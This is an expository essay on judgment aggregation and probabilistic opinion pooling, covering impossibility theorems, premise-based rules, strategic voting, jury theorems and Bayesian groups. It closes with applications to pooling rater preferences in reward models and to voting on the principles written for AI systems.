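A group could leave some questions open, but its choice of rules is still limited if it must accept whatever follows from the propositions it accepts. In *Judgment aggregation without full rationality*, Dietrich and List show that on agendas like those in the 2007 theorem, the only rules left are oligarchies, in which the group accepts exactly what a fixed set of members all accept. If all members count equally, that set includes everyone, so the group accepts only what is unanimous.

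A group can use supermajorities if it does not need to accept everything that follows from its judgments. On the climate agenda, a threshold above two thirds always gives consistent judgments, because any three majorities of that size share a member. But suppose that four of ten experts accept all three propositions, three accept only p, and three accept only the link. With a threshold of seven, the panel accepts p and the link but has no view on q, even though q follows from them.

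Another way to get consistent group judgments is to rely on members' judgments following certain patterns. Dietrich and List showed in 2010 that majority voting is consistent if every minimal inconsistent set of propositions on the agenda includes two that no member accepts together. For numerical estimates, taking the median of each quantity gives consistent results if, for any two experts, the same one gives the higher estimate every time, because one expert then has the middle estimate of every quantity. The GDP panel doesn't meet this condition, since Expert 2 has the lowest estimate of productivity and the highest of employment. Discussion may bring members' judgments into such a pattern, but no rule can guarantee this.

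The meaning of "if" also matters. In another 2010 paper, Dietrich reads it as a subjunctive, so someone can accept q and still deny that p would bring it about. The climate panel can then accept p and the link by majority, and accept q if at least one expert does. These three judgments never conflict, because if p and the link both win majorities, some expert accepts both and therefore q. The drawback is that the threshold for accepting q is very low.

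### Premises first

The most popular way to give up independence is the premise-based rule. The group votes on some questions, the premises, and derives the other answers from the results. The GDP panel could multiply its median estimates of productivity and employment and report a GDP of 2,756 billion. The answers are consistent, but they depend on the choice of premises. If the panel treats GDP and employment as premises instead, it reports a GDP of 2,900 billion and productivity of about 111.5 thousand euros rather than 106 thousand. In a system such as the economy or the climate, it may be unclear which quantities are basic.

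A premise-based rule can also overrule a unanimous group. Suppose a defendant is liable only if the contract was valid, it forbade the action and the defendant did it. Each of three judges rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two. All three therefore think the defendant is not liable, but each condition passes by two votes to one, so the court finds the defendant liable. This cannot happen with only two conditions, because any two majorities share at least one judge, and that judge would accept both conditions and favour liability.

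Dietrich and Mongin (2010), in *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation*, examine whether a better rule could avoid this. They require independence only for the premises, but require the group to respect unanimous judgments on every proposition. In the case with three conditions, if the court must also apply the same test to every premise and to its negation, one judge will dictate the outcome. The assumption of a common test is unnecessary if chains of inferences also connect all the premises. One member then dictates the premises, and everything else too if the premises always settle the remaining questions.

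Dietrich and Mongin think that many legal agendas lack such chains. A legal doctrine does not work like "if" in standard logic, and someone who rejects it may be committed to little else. Non-dictatorial rules exist for these agendas, but majority voting on the premises can still reach a verdict that every judge rejects.

It is debatable whether a court should always respect unanimity, since three judges can agree that a defendant is not liable but disagree about every reason for that verdict. In *Aggregation theory and the relevance of some issues to others* (2015), Dietrich requires groups to respect unanimity only on propositions that have a single possible explanation, and "not liable" has more than one. He also weakens independence, so that the group's judgment on a question may depend on members' judgments on any question relevant to it. This permits rules that take questions in order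 of priority, inferring an answer where earlier answers settle it and voting otherwise. Dietrich still proves four impossibility theorems for these weaker conditions, one of which also covers Arrow's theorem for rankings with ties.

Scoring rules, which Dietrich studied in 2014, need no premises. They give each possible judgment a score based on members' judgments and choose the consistent set with the highest total. One version chooses the consistent set with the fewest total disagreements with members' judgments. For the climate panel, each expert's set has four disagreements and the only other consistent set has five, so the experts' three sets tie.

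### Strategic voting and the choice of agenda

Rules that violate independence give members opportunities to gain by lying. In the breach of contract case with two conditions, the court finds the defendant liable under the premise-based rule. The third judge disagrees because she thinks the defendant did the action but the contract did not forbid it. As List points out, she can get the verdict she believes in by claiming that the defendant did not do it.

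In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List proved that, for yes-or-no judgments, a rule cannot be manipulated if and only if it satisfies independence and never makes the group reject a proposition because more people support it. Together with the theorem from the same year, this means that on richly connected agendas only dictatorships are consistent, respect unanimity and cannot be manipulated. Even when a rule can be manipulated, whether a judge has a reason to lie depends on what the judge cares about. Under the premise-based rule, a judge who cares about getting each premise right has no reason to lie, but one who cares only about the verdict may.

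The 2026 paper extends the analysis to numerical estimates. Expert 1 estimates productivity at 116 thousand euros, while the average is 103 thousand. By reporting 155 thousand, Expert 1 can raise the average to 116 thousand. The same lie would leave the median at 106 thousand. But when the panel derives GDP from the other two medians, an expert can move the GDP figure toward their own estimate by lying. Expert 2 estimates GDP at 3,393 billion, above the panel's 2,756 billion. If Expert 2 reports a productivity of 116 thousand instead of 87 thousand, the median productivity rises to 116 thousand and the panel's GDP figure to 3,016 billion.

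Dietrich and List's Theorem 2 generalises this example: any non-manipulable rule that satisfies universality must also satisfy issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity. If a group's answer to one question depends on members' answers to another, a member can sometimes misreport their answer to the second question to move the group's answer to the first towards what they believe. It follows (Theorem 3) that on agendas like the GDP panel's, no non-manipulable rule satisfies universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality. Giving up either of the two conditions that seemed easiest to drop therefore leaves a group open to strategic voting.

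Whoever sets the agenda can also manipulate the result. The climate panel rejects q if it votes only on q, but accepts q if it votes on p and the link and derives q from them. Dietrich's *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation* (2016) characterises the rules whose results do not depend on the choice of propositions in this way. Independence is again a central condition.

### Are larger groups more often right?

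Many groups want their answers to be true as well as consistent. In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on a competition at a country fair, where about 800 people had guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198.

Condorcet's jury theorem gives one explanation for such successes. Suppose each member of a group has the same chance, above one half, of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and that their errors are independent. The probability that the majority is right then grows with the size of the group and approaches 1. If each member is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right about 65% of the time in a group of three and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

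In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises* (2013), Dietrich and Spiekermann object that members' errors are not independent, because members share evidence. If a misleading report persuades one juror, it will probably persuade others. Independence becomes plausible again if we hold fixed everything that influences several members at once, including the evidence. But then we can't plausibly assume that each member is always more likely to be right than wrong, because the evidence is sometimes misleading. They assume only that members tend to be competent, meaning that any given chance of being right above one half is at least as probable as the chance equally far below it.

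For example, suppose that the evidence is good in 80% of cases, where each member is right with probability 0.7, and misleading in 20%, where each is right with probability 0.3. A single member is right 62% of the time and a majority of three about 67% of the time. Larger groups do better, as Condorcet thought, but they cannot exceed 80%, because a very large group will almost certainly be wrong whenever the evidence is misleading.

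Dietrich and List's 2026 paper extends both results to numerical questions and the median. Competence now means that a member is more likely than not to avoid overestimating the quantity, and likewise to avoid underestimating it. Under Condorcet's strong assumptions, the medians of a very large group are almost certainly true and therefore consistent. The weaker assumptions don't guarantee this, so a larger panel may not solve the GDP problem.

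Shared evidence also affects whether a group should talk before it votes. In *Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds* (2024), Dietrich and Spiekermann model members who each hold some pieces of evidence and may pass them on. Without discussion, a vote can count a widely known fact once for everyone who knows it, give a well-informed member no more weight than an ignorant one, and miss conclusions that require facts held by different people. Discussion usually reduces these failures and makes the majority more reliable. But it can also do harm by spreading a fact that many members already know, which gives that fact even more weight in the vote.

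## Merging beliefs and values, and the case of AI trained on many people's feedback

### Averaging probabilities

The climate panel's inconsistency disappears if the experts report probabilities and the panel averages them. If each "yes" counts as probability 1 and each "no" as 0, the panel assigns probability 2/3 to p, 2/3 to the link, and 1/3 to q. These probabilities are coherent, because someone would hold exactly these beliefs if they knew that one expert was right about everything but had no idea which.

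Dietrich and List (2017), in *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, prove that on a large class of agendas, a pooling rule must be linear if it satisfies independence and makes the group certain of whatever all its members are certain of. Under a linear rule, the group's probability for each proposition is a weighted average of the members' probabilities, with the same weights for every proposition. For yes-or-no judgments, similar conditions lead to dictatorship.

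The inconsistency returns if the panel turns its probabilities back into yes-or-no beliefs. If it believes whatever is more likely than not, it again accepts p and the link but rejects q. In 2018, Dietrich and List showed that a single person who derives yes-or-no beliefs from her degrees of belief faces a similar impossibility, which follows from their version of Arrow's theorem.

People can also manipulate averaging by misreporting their beliefs. If two people give a claim probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the average is 0.7, but the second person can bring it down to 0.5 by reporting 0.1. In *The impossibility of non-manipulable probability aggregation*, Dietrich and List (2023) prove that, unless the group considers only one proposition and its negation, dictatorships are the only non-manipulable pooling rules that adopt a probability function whenever all members share it.

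### Pooling before or after the evidence

Suppose the same two people both learn of evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs, multiplies each person's odds by three. The first person's odds rise from 9 to 27 and the second's from 1 to 3, so their probabilities become about 0.964 and 0.75, which average 0.857. But if they pool their probabilities first, they start from 0.7, and the evidence raises this to 0.875.

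Geometric pooling avoids the discrepancy. For each possibility, the group raises each member's probability to the power of that member's weight and multiplies the results. It then rescales these products so that they add up to 1 across the possibilities. If two members with weights of 1/2 give the claim probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the claim gets √(0.9 × 0.5) and its negation gets √(0.1 × 0.5). The first number is three times the second, so the group's probability for the claim is 0.75.

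| | Pool, then update | Update, then pool |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pooling | 0.875 | 0.857 |
| Geometric pooling | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Russell, Hawthorne and Buchak (2014), in *Groupthink*, argue that groups should follow Bayes' rule for the same reason as individuals: a bookmaker could otherwise exploit them. Before the evidence arrives, the linear group would pay €87.50 for a ticket worth €100 if the claim is true, with a refund if the evidence never appears. Once the evidence appears, the group would sell the ticket for €85.71, losing €1.79. With a small side bet on the evidence, the bookmaker can also profit if the evidence never appears.

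Bayes' rule applies when people learn that something is true. A related rule by Richard Jeffrey covers experiences that only make something more or less probable, such as a glimpse of a coloured cloth in poor light. In 2016, Dietrich, List and Richard Bradley derived both rules from the same two principles. Revised beliefs must incorporate what the person has learned, and beliefs must stay the same where the experience gives no information.

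### Which groups can follow Bayes' rule?

In *A theory of Bayesian groups* (2019), Dietrich determines which pooling rules let a group follow Bayes' rule. He assumes that the group's probabilities depend only on its members' current probabilities, that there are finitely many possible worlds but more than two, and that at least one world has positive probability for every member. Most of his theorems also require that the group find all worlds equally likely if every member does, and that small changes in members' probabilities never make the group's probabilities jump.

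Only weighted geometric rules meet these conditions. The allowed weights depend on who learns the evidence and whether the group had a probability for it. For example, a group may have probabilities for tomorrow's weather but none for what the radio will forecast. It can still update on a forecast of rain if its members know how likely that forecast would be in each kind of weather.

| Who learns the evidence | The group had a probability for it | The group had none |
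|---|---|---|
| All members | At least one weight is positive | The weights add up to 1 |
| Exactly one member | All weights are positive | Every weight is 1 |
| Any number of members | All weights are positive | No rule works |

The first example shows where the last column comes from, although it has too few worlds for the theorems to apply. With weights w₁ and w₂, evidence that both people learn multiplies the group's odds by 3 to the power w₁ + w₂. The factor should be 3, so the weights must add up to 1. If only the first person learns the evidence, the factor is 3 to the power w₁, so w₁ must be 1. Likewise, w₂ must be 1 if only the second person learns it. But two weights of 1 add up to 2, so no choice of weights works for both shared and private evidence.

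Weights of 1 suit people with separate evidence. If two people start with even odds and each reaches a probability of 0.9 from separate evidence, their combined evidence supports odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of about 0.988. If they have both read the same report, weights of 1 count that report twice.

An ideal Bayesian group would have a probability for everything it might learn, including radio forecasts, so only the middle column would apply to it. Dietrich therefore does not conclude from the bottom right cell that groups cannot be rational. But real groups rarely come close to the Bayesian ideal, because their members would have to agree on probabilities for a huge number of events.

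A more practical worry is that geometric pooling lets any member with a positive weight veto a possibility by giving it probability 0. Dietrich considers this plausible for rational members, since someone who is certain presumably has conclusive evidence. But in an ordinary committee, the veto gives a great deal of power to whoever is most dogmatic. If the members' vetoes together rule out every world, geometric pooling gives no answer. Dietrich proves that any rule that also covers such groups must follow a single member, and for four of the six cases in the table, no such rule exists.

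### Two gentlemen and a duel

A group that acts needs values as well as beliefs. In *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021), Dietrich adapts an example by Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler in which two gentlemen must decide whether to fight a duel. Gentleman 1 wins if he is stronger, and Gentleman 2 wins if he is stronger or has a better weapon. Not fighting has a value of 0 for both.

| | Value if 1 wins | Value if 2 wins | Probability that 1 is stronger | Probability that 2 is stronger | Probability that 2 has a better weapon |
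|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentleman 1 | 1 | −5 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Gentleman 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Group, linear beliefs | 0.5 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Group, geometric beliefs | 0.5 | −2 | 0.504 | 0.122 | 0.374 |

Each gentleman wants to fight because he expects to win. The expected value of the duel is 0.10 for the first and 0.85 for the second. For the group it is about −0.75 with either kind of pooling, so the group prefers not to fight.

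Now both men learn that Gentleman 2 does not have a better weapon. If the linear group updates its own earlier probabilities, the duel has an expected value of 0.08 and the group should fight. But if it pools the gentlemen's updated probabilities, the expected value is −0.19 and it should not fight. So a linear group that plans to fight if Gentleman 2 has no better weapon will abandon that plan once both men learn that he has none. For the geometric group, the expected value is 0.01 either way, so it sticks to its plan.

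Dietrich's theorem generalises this example. He assumes that each member and the group maximise expected utility, that the number of states of the world is finite and not exactly two, and that at least one state is possible in everyone's view. Members' values are fixed, but their beliefs may change in any way that respects these assumptions. He then imposes three conditions:

- **Dynamic rationality:** When everyone learns that an event has occurred, the group's new preferences are its old ones conditional on that event.
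- **Minimal Pareto:** If all members have the same beliefs about everything and are all indifferent between two options, the group is indifferent too.
- **Continuity:** The group's preferences depend continuously on its members' preferences.

A rule satisfies all three if and only if the group's utility for an outcome x and its probability for a state s have the form

U(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x)

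P(s) = k · p₁(s)^b₁ · … · pₙ(s)^bₙ

up to a constant that may be added to U. The belief weights b₁, …, bₙ are non-negative and add up to 1, and k rescales the probabilities. Values therefore combine linearly, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and beliefs combine geometrically. The value weights a₁, …, aₙ can even be negative, though a slightly stronger Pareto condition makes them positive. In a second version of the theorem, members' values may change too. The weights may then depend on members' values but never on their beliefs.

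The theorem excludes the case of two states because the first condition is too weak there. Learning an event then either changes nothing or reveals the true state, so linear pooling also satisfies the condition.

Minimal Pareto is weaker than the usual requirement to respect unanimous preferences, which would commit the group to the duel. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler had already limited that requirement to options whose results depend only on events with agreed probabilities, which led them to linear pooling of beliefs as well as values. Dietrich objects that people can agree on a probability for conflicting reasons. Some may expect Brexit to harm the economy because they think government advisers said so and were right, while others expect it because they think the advisers denied it and were wrong. He therefore requires the group to respect unanimity only when its members agree about everything.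 Such a group can plan consistently, but it is free to overrule its members in nearly every realistic case.

Linear pooling also has the advantage that its results don't depend on how the group divides the states. In the duel, suppose the group asks only whether Gentleman 2 is stronger, and treats the other two states as one. With geometric pooling, the group's probability that he is stronger falls from 0.122 to 0.088, although neither man has changed his mind. With linear pooling, it is 0.10 either way. Dietrich replies that an ideally rational group would use the finest possible division, so the problem would not arise. He adds that in practice people revise their own probabilities when someone points out new distinctions, so linear pooling isn't stable either. The second reply seems weaker, because a change in members' beliefs is a reason for the group's beliefs to change, whereas regrouping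 the states is not.

### Training an AI model as a kind of vote

Dietrich and List mention only two AI examples in their 2026 paper, the outputs of AI agents and the merging of databases. AI researchers have applied social choice theory to how companies train language models. Halpern, Micha and colleagues survey this work in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026).

In a common method, people see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a learned function that scores answers by how people are likely to rate them, and then train the language model to give answers with high scores. The reward model usually assumes that a rater prefers answer y to answer z with probability

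1 / (1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z)))

where r(y) and r(z) are the two scores. The formula treats disagreement between raters as random noise around one correct set of scores. If the raters disagree about values, no such set exists, and the fitting procedure has to strike a compromise.

In an idealised case, that compromise is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. If the developers know what share of raters prefers each answer to each other answer, and the reward model can give every answer any score, the model ranks the answers by their Borda scores. An answer's Borda score is the probability that a random rater prefers it to a random alternative. The best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one, and the predicted rate rises with the score, so both scores rank the answers in the same order.

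Suppose a user asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, and the model can give a verdict, an overview of the arguments, or a refusal. Sixty percent of raters rank these in the order verdict, overview, refusal. The other 40 percent dislike being lectured and rank them overview, refusal, verdict. The table gives the Borda scores for two mixes of sample answers, counting a comparison between two answers of the same kind as half a win.

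| | Each kind makes up a third of the samples | 45% verdicts, 45% overviews, 10% refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 0.567 | 0.555 |
| Overview | 0.633 | 0.505 |
| Refusal | 0.300 | 0.230 |

In the first column, the overview scores highest, although 60 percent of raters prefer the verdict to either alternative. This is typical of Borda scores, which favour answers that few people object to. Some would welcome that in a system that millions of people use, while critics of the rule complain that it rewards bland answers. The result in the second column is harder to defend. The raters' opinions are the same, but the verdict now wins because the sample contains fewer refusals.

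Halpern and colleagues consider this sensitivity especially serious for language models, which tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer. One remedy gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but developers must then decide which answers count as close. Many developers make the choice of voting rule even less visible by first reducing the raters' choices to a single majority label for each pair of answers. The reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests they win, and the verdict comes first in both columns.

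Real reward models can also depart from the idealised case because they score all answers with the same limited set of parameters. A model that fits most comparisons well may therefore get others wrong, including some on which every rater agrees. Further training can magnify such errors. In the standard formula, this training multiplies the odds of answer y over answer z by e to the power of β(r(y) − r(z)), where r is an answer's score and β measures how strongly the developers push for high scores. With β = 10, a score difference of 0.3 multiplies the odds in favour of the better-scoring answer by about 20.

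Dietrich's work on unanimity suggests another problem. Suppose two raters, a tenant and a landlord, both prefer an answer that recommends rent control. The tenant expects rent control to lower her rent, while the landlord expects it to discourage building and raise the rents on his uncontrolled flats. Like the two gentlemen, they agree only because they disagree about the facts. A reward model that learns only which answer people prefer cannot separate their beliefs from their values, so it can't combine the beliefs in one way and the values in another, as Dietrich's theorem requires.

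### Stronger preferences and separate groups

One reply is that feedback could reveal how strongly people feel. If each rater makes only one comparison, a population indifferent between two answers looks the same as one evenly split between passionate supporters of each. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater can distinguish such populations, under certain assumptions about how people choose. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can also help, as can recording how long they take to decide.

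Even with such data, developers would have to decide how to use the intensities. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the raters and 1 to the rest. The answers have the same average value, but a rule that multiplies people's values ranks the first higher. Developers would also have to decide whether a 3 from one rater means as much as a 3 from another. The parents faced the same difficulty with moral theories that have different scales.

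A system could also avoid some compromises by giving different groups different answers. For example, it could give the verdict on eating meat to users who want one and the overview to everyone else. This works best where an answer affects only the person who asked, but many decisions about an AI system affect everyone at once. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, list several that they want the public to influence, including whether to build a system for a given purpose, which data to train it on and what goals to train it for.

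### Voting on an AI's principles

Some developers train models to follow a written list of principles, often called a constitution. Halpern and colleagues point out that such a list is itself the product of aggregation, and that someone still has to resolve conflicts between the principles. Dietrich and List's results on connected questions suggest that conflicts can arise even if everyone who votes on the list is consistent.

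| | Children may use the assistant | Nobody else may see a user's conversations | Parents may see their child's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Member 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each member has a workable policy. The first keeps children off the assistant, the second makes an exception to privacy, and the third gives children the same privacy as adults. Majority voting adopts all three rules, but they contradict each other when a child starts a conversation.

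Dietrich and List's 2026 impossibility theorem covers this case, though they do not discuss principles for AI, because the three rules are jointly inconsistent while any two of them are compatible. With a premise-based rule, the outcome would again depend on the choice of premises. Parents may not see the conversations if the premises are children's access and privacy, but privacy has an exception if they are children's access and parents' rights. Voting on complete policies would at least ensure a consistent result, but here the three policies would tie with one vote each. If nobody notices the contradiction, training will determine how the model resolves it, without a vote.

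### An AI that is unsure about value

Developers might instead want an AI system to give some credence to several moral theories and maximise expected value across them. Dietrich and Jabarian's examples concern human decisions, but their formulas do not require a human agent. In the vaccination case, telling the system to maximise expected value would not settle which vaccine it should choose, because the standard rule favours the compulsory one and the reverse rule favours the voluntary one. The developers could make all four rules agree by having the system treat value as vNM type. But the system would then be certain about a disputed question in ethics, although it was designed to leave such questions open.

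The system also needs credences, and if these come from people, someone has to pool them. Suppose two advisers give the valuation that stresses welfare credences of 0.9 and 0.5. Linear pooling gives 0.7 and geometric pooling gives 0.75. The compulsory vaccine is worth 4 on this valuation and 0 on the other, so under the standard rule it scores 2.8 with linear pooling and 3 with geometric pooling. If another policy is worth 2.9 on both valuations, the system will choose that policy under linear pooling but the vaccine under geometric pooling. Dietrich's argument for geometric pooling is based on how groups should respond to evidence, so it applies here only if moral arguments change people's credences as evidence does.
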